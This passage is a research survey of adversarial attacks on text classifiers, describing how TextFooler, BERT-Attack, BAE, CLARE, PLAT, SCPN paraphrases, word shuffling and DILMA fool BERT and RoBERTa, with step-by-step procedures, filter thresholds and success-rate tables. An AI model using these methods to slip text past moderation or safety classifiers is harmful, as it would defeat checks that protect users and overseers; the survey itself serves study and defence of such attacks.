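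The encoder is much less reliable with smaller errors. In Jin and colleagues' classification experiments, the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity. They take this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It also suggests that the encoder's similarity score mostly reflects how many words differ. If so, a filter based on that score cannot distinguish "sluggish" from "rude" when either is the only change in a 31-word review. Garg and Ramakrishnan found a similar problem when they added insertions to a word-replacement attack. The encoder's similarity scores rose, but human raters found the texts less natural and labelled them correctly less often.

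The last filter uses a language model to test whether the new word is likely in its context. Some attacks set a minimum probability for the word itself, while others measure the perplexity of the text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 80 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words. Filtering by perplexity helps keep sentences fluent but does little to preserve their meaning. "The waiter was gradual" would score badly, but "The waiter was rude" would pass easily even if "rude" changed the original meaning.

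Each filter has a threshold, and a small change to it can let in many more candidates. Suppose six adjectives have these cosines with "slow" (invented figures): "sluggish" 0.85, "unhurried" 0.78, "tardy" 0.72, "dull" 0.64, "gradual" 0.58 and "lazy" 0.53. A threshold of 0.7 admits the first three. Lowering it to 0.5 admits all six, but the three it adds are poor replacements. If ten words in the restaurant review each went from three candidates to six, the number of possible texts, counting the original words as options, would grow from 4¹⁰, about 1 million, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million.

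Jin and colleagues say they used a threshold of 0.7 for TextFooler, while Morris and colleagues list the attack with 0.5. Two experiments with "TextFooler" may therefore have tested quite different sets of candidate words.

In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, which introduced CLARE, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of removing filters altogether. They attacked a BERT classifier of news articles three times, with these results.

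| Filters in CLARE | Success rate | Perplexity | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |
| No sentence-encoder filter | 82.4% | 86.8 | 0.70 |
| No language-model filter | 95.7% | 162.8 | 0.61 |

Without the language-model filter, the attack almost always succeeded, but the texts were far less fluent. Li, Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added a language-model filter to TextFooler, which originally had none. Its success rate on Yelp restaurant reviews fell from 77.0% to 34.0%, and the perplexity of its texts fell from 163 to 90.

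### TextFooler from start to finish

TextFooler was the standard baseline for the attacks that followed it. It is a score-based attack and works through these steps:

1. Score each word by deletion. If a deletion flips the label, add the rise in the new label's probability to the score.
2. Sort the words by score and discard function words such as "the" and "when".
3. Take the first word on the list and find up to 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, all with a cosine above 0.7.
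4. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard it if the sentence encoder's similarity score is too low.
6. Submit the remaining versions to the victim. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label the most and return to step 3 with the next word.

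In the restaurant review, with the same invented probabilities as before, TextFooler first changes "wonderful" to "superb" and "apologised" to "atoned", which leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.60. Changing "replaced" to "substituted" might then lower it to 0.41, which flips the label. The altered passage reads "Then the manager atoned and substituted it. The main course was superb." Each replacement is defensible, but the first sentence doesn't sound like something a diner would write.

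Jin and colleagues describe step 5 in two ways. In the prose, the encoder compares the new version with the original text, but in the pseudocode the comparison is with the text as altered so far. The second is more lenient, since a series of small changes can each pass the test while the text becomes less and less like the original.

They tested the attack on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of classifier before and after the attack.

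| Texts | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

These results were striking in 2019 because hardly anyone had yet attacked BERT as a text classifier. BERT did better than the older networks on every dataset, but not by enough to matter. To fool BERT, TextFooler changed from 6% of the words in full film reviews to 22% in news items. On SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs for textual entailment, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%.

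Fake-news classifiers resisted TextFooler best because, although it could easily make them label real articles as fake, making them label fake articles as real was much harder.

Jin and colleagues also list three kinds of mistake that the filters missed. Some replacements had the wrong sense, as with "testify". Others were ungrammatical. For example, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun. The third kind depends on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" would rarely affect the sentiment of a review, but it matters in textual entailment, because "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running but not that a girl is.

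### Replacements that fit the context

TextFooler finds candidate replacements by comparing individual words and uses the context only to reject candidates. Three attacks from 2020 instead generate candidates with a masked language model.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the complete sentence, with no word masked, and takes its most likely predictions at each position as candidates. The original word therefore still influences the predictions. If the attacker masked "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". One run of BERT on the original text supplies the candidates for every position, whereas masking requires a new run for each hidden word.

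BERT splits rare words into pieces. To replace such a word, BERT-Attack combines the candidates for its pieces, joins each combination into a word, and ranks the results by perplexity. Skipping these words weakened the attack on Yelp reviews, leaving the classifier with 7.1% accuracy instead of 5.1%.

BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms even when it sees the original word. For sentiment tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues therefore remove antonyms using a dictionary. They acknowledge that antonyms and unrelated words sometimes still get through. The next table compares how their attack and TextFooler perform against BERT.

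| Texts | Accuracy under attack: TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Words changed: TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Queries: TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 4.1% | 743 | 273 |
| Full film reviews | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1,134 | 454 |
| News topics | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% | 357 | 213 |
| Fake news | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 4,403 | 1,558 |

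BERT-Attack fooled the classifier only slightly more often. Its main advantage was needing fewer changes and fewer queries. Allowing more candidates per word raised the success rate further and lowered the similarity score by less than 2%. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that the additional candidates were all reasonable, but this relies heavily on a sentence encoder that is not very sensitive to a single bad word.

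BAE masks a word and uses a language model to suggest replacements. It can also insert a new word beside an existing one. Candidates must pass the sentence encoder check, and replacements must also match the original word's part of speech. BAE uses context because TextFooler's method has trouble with words like "poor". In a complaint about poor restaurant service, a list of synonyms may include "broke", whereas a language model is more likely to suggest "terrible".

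Garg and Ramakrishnan tested replacement and insertion separately and together. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, replacement alone cut accuracy from 95% to 31%, and insertion alone cut it to 25%. Allowing either one at each word cut it to 16%, and doing both at the same word cut it to 12%. TextFooler cut it to 27%. Insertion is effective partly because it leaves every original word in place, which keeps the encoder's similarity score high.

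Replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets, although it had beaten TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons on the older networks. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that a BERT classifier is hard to fool with words generated by BERT because the classifier and the language model started from the same parameters. Results from CLARE support this only modestly. CLARE normally uses a small version of RoBERTa. When it used BERT instead, its success rate against a BERT classifier fell by less than one percentage point, but it had to change 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%.

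CLARE adds a third operation to replacement and insertion. It can merge two neighbouring words into one, for instance "main course" into "entrée", or into "course", which amounts to deleting "main". All three operations put a mask in the text and fill it from the candidate set

Z = { z ∈ V : p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ }.

Here V is the language model's vocabulary, x̃ is the text with the mask, and x̃_z is that text with the word z in place of the mask. The language-model filter uses the threshold k, and the sentence-encoder filter uses the threshold ℓ. CLARE picks the word from Z that makes the victim classifier least confident in the correct label.

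CLARE also works in a different order from BERT-Attack and BAE, which rank positions by how much the original word matters before looking at replacements. CLARE first finds the best replacement, insertion and merger at every position, keeps the strongest, and then applies these edits starting with the most damaging. Even when Li, Zhang and colleagues restricted CLARE to replacements, it succeeded on 66.7% of news articles, against 63.4% for BERT-Attack. Insertions alone reached 68.1%, mergers alone 47.2%, and all three together 79.1%.

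| Attack on BERT | Restaurant reviews: success | Words changed | Perplexity | News: success | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | – | – | 52 | – | – | 63 |
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163 | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 91 | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 84 | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 |

These success rates are much lower than those the original papers report for the same attacks. BERT-Attack's figures for Yelp imply a success rate of about 95%, compared with 72% in the table. Li, Zhang and colleagues used only texts of up to 100 tokens, and the thresholds may also have differed. The table is therefore useful for comparing the attacks with each other, but not for judging how vulnerable BERT is.

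CLARE can also attack words that are missing from TextFooler's vocabulary. In a news item about the resignation of the government's "cybersecurity chief", CLARE's candidates for "cybersecurity" included "surveillance" and "encryption". Its candidates to replace both words with one included "scientist" and "secretary". The candidates fit the sentence, and most preserve the article's topic, but replacing "cybersecurity chief" with "secretary" changes who resigned.

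Insertions carry a similar risk. In one entailment example, a character says a magic word but "nothing happened", and CLARE changed this to "nothing unexpected happened". Li, Zhang and colleagues present this as a successful attack. In the new version, the spell may have worked exactly as she expected, so it is doubtful that the original label is still correct.

### Candidates from large language models

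*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents LLM-Attack, which keeps the usual ranking of words but prompts a chatbot-style model, ChatGLM-Pro, for 15 synonyms of each word, given the sentence it appears in. LLM-Attack skips names and pronouns, because replacing them tends to alter facts or break the grammar. It also filters the candidates by part of speech, word-vector distance and sentence similarity. Unusually, the sentence encoder is there to catch answers that contain more than the requested words.

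Wang, Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler and BAE against BERT on 500 texts from each dataset, once with the attacks' original constraints and once with those of LLM-Attack.

| Attack | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original constraints | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original constraints | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
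| BAE, LLM-Attack's constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under equal constraints, LLM-Attack beat BAE but lost to TextFooler on all three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours TextFooler, which draws its candidates from the kind of vectors that one of the filters uses and can try more candidates per word. But the language model improved the quality of the text. Two human raters gave 89% of LLM-Attack's adversarial examples the correct label and suspected a computer's involvement in 13%. TextFooler's figures under the same constraints were 78% and 57%. These numbers are rough because there were only two raters.

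Older sources of replacement words are still in use. GAversary, a genetic attack from 2026, relies on counter-fitted vectors, although it looks for words that fit the gap. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* gives results for both GAversary and BAE, which uses a masked language model. In one film review, BAE changed "tears" to "greed" and GAversary changed it to "crying"; in another, BAE changed "powerful" to "short" and GAversary changed it to "emphatic". GAversary's words are closer in meaning but fit the grammar less well. All the attacks in the paper also replaced names, for example "Melbourne" with other Australian cities, which occur in similar contexts. The paper suggests detecting names automatically and leaving them unchanged, as LLM-Attack already does.

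*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) retests TextFooler and BERT-Attack and reports that RoBERTa withstood BERT-Attack completely, but this result is based on seven attacked texts. In a two-label task, TextFooler reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy from 48% to 3%, but the classifier was doing no better than guessing before the attack. The experiment therefore shows little about how well either attack works against a properly trained classifier.

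### Why replacing words works

One common explanation is that replacements are often rare words that the classifier has learned little about. A very simple classifier might add up one weight per word, where each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in positive training reviews to its frequency in negative ones. If "waiter" is equally common in both, its weight is 0. If "steward" happens to occur in only five reviews, one positive and four negative, its weight is log(1/4), or about −1.39, because of chance in a small sample. If the weights in the restaurant review add up to 1.5 in favor of "positive", replacing "waiter" with "steward" lowers the total to about 0.11.

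BERT is far more complicated than this, but it also learns from how often words go with labels. The rare-word explanation fits replacements such as "atoned". It also fits BERT-Attack's change from "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", which made a classifier label a positive film review as negative. But it cannot explain every successful attack, because attacks that use masked language models succeed even though these models seldom propose rare words. For example, BERT-Attack flipped the label of another film review from negative to positive by changing "story" to "plot", both ordinary words in film reviews.

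The other explanation is that classifiers rely on a few cues that went with a label in the training data, whether or not those cues carry the meaning. BERT-Attack changed about six words in an average Yelp review of 157 words, and Li, Ma and colleagues infer that the classifier had been judging the whole review by a handful of words. On news articles, 64% of CLARE's replacements were nouns, as one would expect if the classifier identifies topics by characteristic nouns. CLARE changed the classifier's label for an article about mobile phones from science and technology to business by replacing "live television" with "cable television" and "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm", although a reader would find the same topic in both versions.

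The position of the change matters as well. BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell to 11.5% when TextFooler changed the most influential words, but only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues had it change the same share of words at random positions. This gap suggests that unfamiliar words alone are not enough to confuse BERT wherever they appear.

Some attacks succeed because the replacement changes what the text says. Wang, Wang and colleagues show a film review in which BAE replaced "silly film" with "wonderful film". BAE's success rate on film-review sentences fell from 59.2% to 16.2% under stricter constraints, perhaps partly because they ruled out changes like this. But the constraints also rule out some good replacements, so we cannot tell from the size of the drop how many of the original successes were genuine.

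## Rearranging phrases within a sentence

The last sentence of the restaurant review, "We will go back", means the same as "Back we will go". The same four words can also form "Will we go back?", which expresses doubt, or "go we back will", which means nothing. Attackers look for orders that keep the meaning, while other researchers scramble sentences to test whether a classifier's output changes when the meaning is lost.

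Whether a classifier should keep its label depends on how the sentence is rearranged. Moving a clause to the front, turning an active sentence into a passive one, or splitting and joining clauses should not change the label, so a classifier that changes it is too sensitive. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) calls this error oversensitivity. Scrambling a sentence leaves it with no correct label, so a classifier that confidently returns the original label is too stable.

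The table applies both operations to the restaurant review.

| Operation | Result | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a word to the front | "Back we will go." | Same label |
| Active to passive | "Then the manager apologised and the soup was replaced." | Same label |
| Splitting a sentence | "The waiter was slow. The soup came cold." | Same label |
| Swapping two nouns | "The soup was slow and the waiter came cold." | Depends on the new meaning |
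| Scrambling | "cold the was soup and slow came waiter the" | No label, or low confidence |

The last row applies when the classifier is given only the scrambled sentence. If the other four sentences of the review stayed intact, a reader could still tell that the review was positive.

### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting et al., 2018) presents SCPN, a network trained to rewrite a sentence in any grammatical structure the user requests.

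Training SCPN required pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. Iyyer and colleagues used over 50 million pairs made by back-translation. A translation system had turned the Czech half of a Czech–English collection into English, which gave each English sentence a second version. A parser then produced a tree showing the grammatical structure of each version. SCPN learned to write the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the tree of the second.

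Nobody wants to draw a full tree for every paraphrase, so the user supplies a template, which contains only the tree's top two levels. For "She drove home", the template says that the sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Another network expands the template into a full tree. SCPN then writes the paraphrase one word at a time, updating its internal state h by

hₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁ ; aₜ ; zₜ]),

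where wₜ₋₁ is the previous word, aₜ summarises the relevant part of the original sentence, and zₜ summarises the relevant part of the requested tree.

The attack works as follows:

1. Pick ten templates at random from the 20 most common ones in the training data.
2. Generate a paraphrase for each.
3. Discard paraphrases that share too few word sequences with the original or score too low on an automatic measure of similarity.
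4. Submit the rest to the victim classifier and keep any that change the label.

The attacker needs only labels, and no more than 11 queries per sentence, because the victim's answers do not influence what SCPN writes.

Iyyer and colleagues attacked an LSTM with SCPN and with ordinary back-translation, giving each method ten attempts per sentence. They counted a sentence as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. Crowd workers then labelled 100 adversarial examples from each method.

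| Texts | Method | Broken | Label kept, according to workers | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Film-review sentences | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Textual entailment | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Textual entailment | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

For the last column, Iyyer and colleagues added paraphrases of the training sentences to the training data. Adding SCPN's paraphrases made the LSTM more robust and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary sentences, but the researchers warn that the gain in robustness applies only to the templates they used.

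One of the successful attacks is almost entirely a rearrangement. SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the classifier misclassified the second version. Other successful attacks also changed the content. One paraphrase dropped the adjectives "moody" and "heartbreaking" from a sentence praising a film, so the 41.8% does not measure sensitivity to word order alone.

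The template can cause such errors. If it requires an opening prepositional phrase, "We booked a table for eight" might become "For eight, we booked a table", which sounds more like a time than a number of guests. The review is still positive, but a fact has changed. In a separate test of 100 SCPN paraphrases, crowd workers judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not paraphrases. Back-translation scored about the same, so the extra control over structure did not reduce quality much.

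### Rules that work on many sentences

SCPN produces a new paraphrase for every sentence, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues looked for short rewriting rules that a developer could reuse to fool a classifier on many texts. They start by finding adversarial examples with the same meaning as the original text, which they call semantically equivalent adversaries. To do this, they generate paraphrases by translating a sentence into Portuguese and French and back again, and use the translation models to score how likely each paraphrase is to be equivalent. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) outlines how the method turns individual paraphrases into rules. The method extracts the part of each sentence that changed, either as exact words or as parts of speech, so that "what colour" → "which colour" can also yield the general rule "what + noun → which + noun". It discards rules that change the meaning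 too often, then greedily selects rules that together fool the classifier on as many different texts as possible. Greedy selection suits this task because a rule adds less when earlier rules already cover the same texts, and this diminishing-returns property underlies the 63% guarantee for greedy search. Finally, a person decides which rules reveal real faults.

Against a simple sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, these rules changed the following shares of correct predictions:

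| Rule | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| "is" → "was" | 4% |
| "movie" → "film" | 2% |
| "film" → "movie" | 1% |
| "this" → "that" | 1% |
| "the" or similar + noun + "is" → "it is" | 1% |

Most of these rules replace words without reordering them. They belong in this section because, like rearrangement, they test whether a classifier gives the same label to different wordings of the same content. The individual percentages are small, but once the rules exist, anyone can apply them by hand without a search.

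A rule that preserves meaning in one text can change it in another. Adapted to the past tense, the last rule would change "The main course was wonderful" to "It was wonderful". In the restaurant review, this sentence follows "Then the manager apologised and replaced it", so the review would now praise the soup instead of the main course.

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared their method with people. Crowd workers had ten attempts to reword each of 100 film-review sentences and could see whether the classifier's label changed. They found a rewording that changed the label but kept the meaning in about 25% of comparisons, and the automatic method did so in about 26%. When workers instead chose from the method's five best suggestions, the figure rose to 33%. People were therefore more useful for checking meaning than for finding the classifier's weaknesses.

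Ribeiro and colleagues took 16 rules that human judges had accepted, applied them to the training data, and retrained the sentiment classifier. Retraining reduced the share of altered sentences on which the rules caused errors from 12.6% to 3.4%, and accuracy on ordinary text did not fall.

### Replacing whole phrases

*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduced PLAT, which replaces phrases instead of moving them. A parser first identifies the phrases in a text, up to a limited size. PLAT ranks their importance by masking them, as some attacks do with words, and starts with the most important one. It replaces that phrase with a blank, which a language model fills with up to 5,000 different phrases, each at most three tokens longer than the original.

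PLAT then tests whether a candidate phrase suits the original label. Lei, Cao and colleagues train a masked language model on the texts of each class, so that one model learns how positive reviews sound and another how negative ones do. For a phrase b with tokens z₁ to zₘ, the likelihood under class y is

L(b, y) = Πₖ p(zₖ | the rest of the text, class y),

and the test uses the ratio

R(b, y) = L(b, y) / max L(b, y′), where y′ ranges over the other classes.

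PLAT rejects a candidate if R is below 1, meaning that the phrase is more typical of another class. It then chooses the remaining candidate that most reduces the victim's confidence in the correct label.

Suppose PLAT attacks "was wonderful" in the restaurant review. Two candidate replacements might be "was quite something", with a likelihood of 0.004 among positive reviews and 0.002 among negative ones, and "was over quickly", with 0.001 and 0.003 (all invented figures). The ratios are 2 and 0.33, so PLAT keeps the first and rejects the second. But "was enormous" could also pass if it is more common in positive reviews, even though it means something different, because the test only checks whether a replacement fits the label.

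Human judges found the same gap in 100 successful attacks on Yelp restaurant reviews. PLAT's texts kept their original sentiment in 77.1% of cases but their meaning in only 39.8%. For CLARE, which replaces, inserts and merges words, the figures were 49.8% and 33.3%. Xu and colleagues had found that CLARE kept the label much more often on news articles and film reviews. The two evaluations used different texts and asked the judges different questions, so neither result shows how often CLARE keeps the label in general.

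One example shows how CLARE could do so badly here. A customer complains that the quality of the food "has really plummeted". CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared", so the classifier's new label, "positive", is at least partly right. PLAT kept the verb and wrote "has also somewhat plummeted", which is still a complaint.

PLAT fooled a BERT classifier on 98.4% of Yelp reviews and 95.7% of news articles, compared with 94.5% and 65.5% for TextFooler. A defence designed for word-level attacks reduced TextFooler's success rate on Yelp to 64.2% but did not reduce PLAT's, which was 99.2%. However, to find the most damaging phrase, PLAT has to submit every candidate that passes the label test, which could take thousands of queries for one phrase. Lei, Cao and colleagues found that the success rate hardly improved beyond 500 candidates, so a version that uses fewer queries would probably work almost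 as well.

### Scrambling experiments

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, define a destructive transformation as a change π to an input x such that π(x) has no correct label. Three of these transformations change only word order, by sorting the words alphabetically, reversing them, or shuffling them so that no two neighbouring words stay together. Crowd workers called about 94% of the sorted and shuffled sentences incomprehensible, against 8% of normal sentences.

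A classifier that depended on sentence structure should do little better than guess on shuffled input. The table shows the share of labels that stayed the same after shuffling in three studies. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) averaged its results over classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another BERT variant. *ShufText* (Taware, Varat and colleagues, 2021) also tested older networks.

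| Task | Study | Classifier | Same label | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Gupta and colleagues | RoBERTa | 84.8% | 50% |
| Film-review sentiment | Pham and colleagues | BERT family | 84.0% | 50% |
| Film-review sentiment | Taware and colleagues | BERT | 83.0% | 50% |
| Film-review sentiment | Taware and colleagues | LSTM | 92.2% | 50% |
| Type of question | Taware and colleagues | BERT | 66.5% | about 17% |
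| Type of question | Taware and colleagues | LSTM | 94.2% | about 17% |
| Grammatical or not | Pham and colleagues | BERT family | 50.7% | 50% |

The three sentiment results for BERT and its relatives, from different groups, agree closely. The classifiers' confidence also stayed high. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's confidence on destroyed film-review sentences averaged 99.1%.

However, sentiment is weak evidence by itself. The crowd workers judged whether a sentence made sense, not whether it sounded positive. Many people could probably guess the sentiment of a scrambled sentence that contained "thrilling". A classifier that does the same is not necessarily wrong, though it should be less confident.

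Tasks that compare two sentences provide better evidence, because it matters who does what to whom. Gupta and colleagues alphabetically sorted the words in the second sentence of each textual-entailment pair, and RoBERTa kept its label in 79% of cases, where guessing among three labels would give 33%. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) also found that random reordering mostly doesn't change the predictions of entailment classifiers. Some pairs got the correct label only after scrambling.

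Pham and colleagues made a harder test by swapping two nouns, which keeps a sentence fairly grammatical. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" They tested classifiers that label pairs of questions as duplicates or not, and the classifiers kept 86.9% of their correct labels after a swap in one of the questions. Half of the pairs were duplicates before the swap, so even if every changed label came from that half, the classifiers still labeled about 74% of those pairs as duplicates.

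### Why classifiers resist reordering but not synonyms

The simple classifier from the discussion of rare words adds up one weight per word, so reordering the words cannot change its score. Certified defences can guarantee this for other classifiers only within limits. However, the simple classifier also gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score, and it has no protection against synonym substitution, because each synonym has its own weight.

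Classifiers built on BERT behave similarly on many tasks, though they are not quite this simple. Pham and colleagues used LIME to measure how much each word contributed to the prediction. In four of six tasks, including sentiment, the contributions hardly changed when the surrounding words moved. The sentiment of a single prominent word was also enough to predict the label of at least 60% of film-review sentences.

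The underlying language models do use word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual masked language models, whose word-level accuracy fell from 44% and 33% to nearly zero when the words were fully scrambled. Fine-tuned models can still use word order if the task requires it. Pham and colleagues' classifiers for judging grammar rejected almost every shuffled sentence. When Taware and colleagues added shuffled sentences to the training data under a separate label, BERT recognised 98% of the shuffled film-review sentences, while an LSTM recognised 33%. Sentiment classifiers seem to ignore word order mainly because their training rarely rewards using it.

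*SenTest* (Chavan, Patankar et al., 2023) directly compared shuffling with synonym replacement, and its results seem at first to contradict this account. It tested classifiers built on sentence encoders, and its synonym attack replaced 20% of the words. These are the accuracies for one encoder, MPNet.

| Texts | Average length | Original | Shuffled | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 words | 96.6% | 76.8% | 95.4% |
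| Emotions in tweets | 19 words | 93.3% | 81.8% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 235 words | 93.8% | 85.5% | 93.2% |
| BBC news | 421 words | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% |

Shuffling did more damage than replacing words with synonyms on questions and film reviews. But Chavan and colleagues chose the words to replace at random, which an attacker would not do. Synonyms are dangerous because an attacker can choose among them, and TextFooler, which searches for damaging replacements, did far more harm to BERT.

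All of these studies also shuffled at random, so they underestimate what a determined attacker could do with word order. Pham and colleagues shuffled some sentences five times. In a task that matches questions with answers, about 89% of correct labels stayed the same after one shuffle, but only about 80% stayed the same across all five. That figure would have been about 57% if the shuffles had acted independently, so the same fragile texts evidently fail repeatedly, which limits the benefit of more attempts. Even so, an attacker who tries several meaning-preserving orders, as SCPN does, will find more errors than a single shuffle suggests.

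### Newer models

The classifiers in the scrambling experiments are all built on models from 2021 or earlier. Many developers still fine-tune such models, and the results should apply to their classifiers as long as keywords predict the labels in their training data in the same way.

There is much less evidence for large language models that classify by following a prompt. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) says that language models can still perform tasks on scrambled input, but it relies on the studies of 2020 and 2021 for this claim. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) describes the robustness of large language models to disrupted structure as unclear. In its experiments, models have to put fixed expressions back in order, which is a different skill from noticing that a review makes no sense. Unlike most fine-tuned classifiers, a prompted model can also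 reply that the text is scrambled. It is an open question how often current models would do so rather than just answer "positive".

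## Rewriting whole sentences

The third sentence of the restaurant review, "Then the manager apologised and replaced it", could be rewritten as "The manager said sorry and brought us a fresh bowl". A word-level attack cannot make this change, because "brought" is not a synonym of "replaced" and "fresh bowl" makes sense only with "brought", so several words have to change together. An attacker who can rewrite the whole sentence has far more versions to try, and most of them read better than a word-by-word substitution such as "Then the manager atoned and substituted it".

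Rewriting a whole sentence makes its meaning harder to control. A word-level attack can compare each new word with the word it replaces, but a rewritten sentence may contain no such pairs. Counting the changes doesn't help much either. The usual count is the edit distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The fresh-bowl version is eight edits from the original. "Then the manager apologised and removed it" is only one edit away, even though it changes the meaning, because the diner no longer gets any soup.

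### Searching near a sentence

The small steps that work on images are not possible with words. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, get small steps back by searching somewhere else. They train a generator G, which turns a list of 100 numbers z into a sentence, and an inverter I, which turns a sentence into such a list. The space of all these lists is called the latent space, and sentences that are close together in it should resemble each other. An attacker can then shift z slightly and let the generator find the words. The attack looks for

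x′ = G(z*), where z* is the point closest to I(x) for which f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x).

The attack picks 100 random points close to I(x), turns them into sentences and submits them to the victim. If no label changes, it widens the range a little and tries again. Once some sentences change the label, it keeps the one whose point is nearest to I(x). The attack needs only the victim's labels, but every round takes another 100 queries. A variant that starts with a wide range and narrows it runs about four times as fast.

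Zhao and colleagues tried this on three textual-entailment classifiers by rewriting the second sentence of each pair. In one pair, the first sentence says that a man in jean shorts is grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. An LSTM switched to "entailment" when the second sentence became "The person is walking a dog", which is a reasonable rewrite. Another classifier switched to "neutral" when it became "A man is winning a race". This sentence still contradicts the first, but only by chance, because it is no longer about walking a dog. The search widens until a label changes, without checking that the new sentence keeps the original meaning, so it can end at a sentence about something else.

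### Training a model to mislead

DILMA, an attack by Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, adjusts the model that does the writing. For each text, it takes a masked language model and trains it further until its sentences fool a classifier. The loss has two terms:

L = β(1 − D(x′, x))² − log(1 − C(x′)).

C(x′) is the probability that a substitute classifier assigns to the correct label. If it falls from 0.82 to 0.20, the second term falls from 1.71 to 0.22. D is a neural network's estimate of the edit distance, so the first term is smallest when the rewrite is exactly one edit from the original, and β sets the weight of this term. Picking a word and counting edits have no useful gradients, so DILMA replaces both with smooth approximations and lowers the whole loss by ordinary gradient descent. It returns the sentence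 with the fewest edits among the sampled sentences that fool the substitute.

Fursov and colleagues used an LSTM trained on half the data as the substitute model and RoBERTa as the victim, so the attack relies on transfer from one to the other. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy before and after the attack, and includes the synonym attack PWWS for comparison.

| Texts | Before | PWWS | DILMA |
|---|---|---|---|
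| Short news texts | 95% | 93% | 86% |
| Requests to a dialogue system | 89% | 74% | 58% |
| Film-review phrases (SST-2) | 94% | 78% | 53% |
| Film-review sentences (Rotten Tomatoes) | 89% | 79% | 76% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives lower accuracies before the attack, 82% and 76% for the two sets of film reviews, so the table is more reliable for comparing attacks than for measuring the damage they do. PWWS also does far less damage here than in Enhos and colleagues' experiment, so this comparison may understate its effectiveness.

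DILMA's lead shrinks or disappears when the score accounts for the number of edits. Fursov and colleagues divided each success by the number of edits it took and averaged over all texts. By this measure, PWWS scored higher than DILMA on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences (0.102 to 0.052), though DILMA still led on SST-2 (0.208 to 0.156). After RoBERTa was trained on adversarial examples, DILMA kept most of its score on SST-2 (0.172), but its score on news fell from 0.022 to 0.004.

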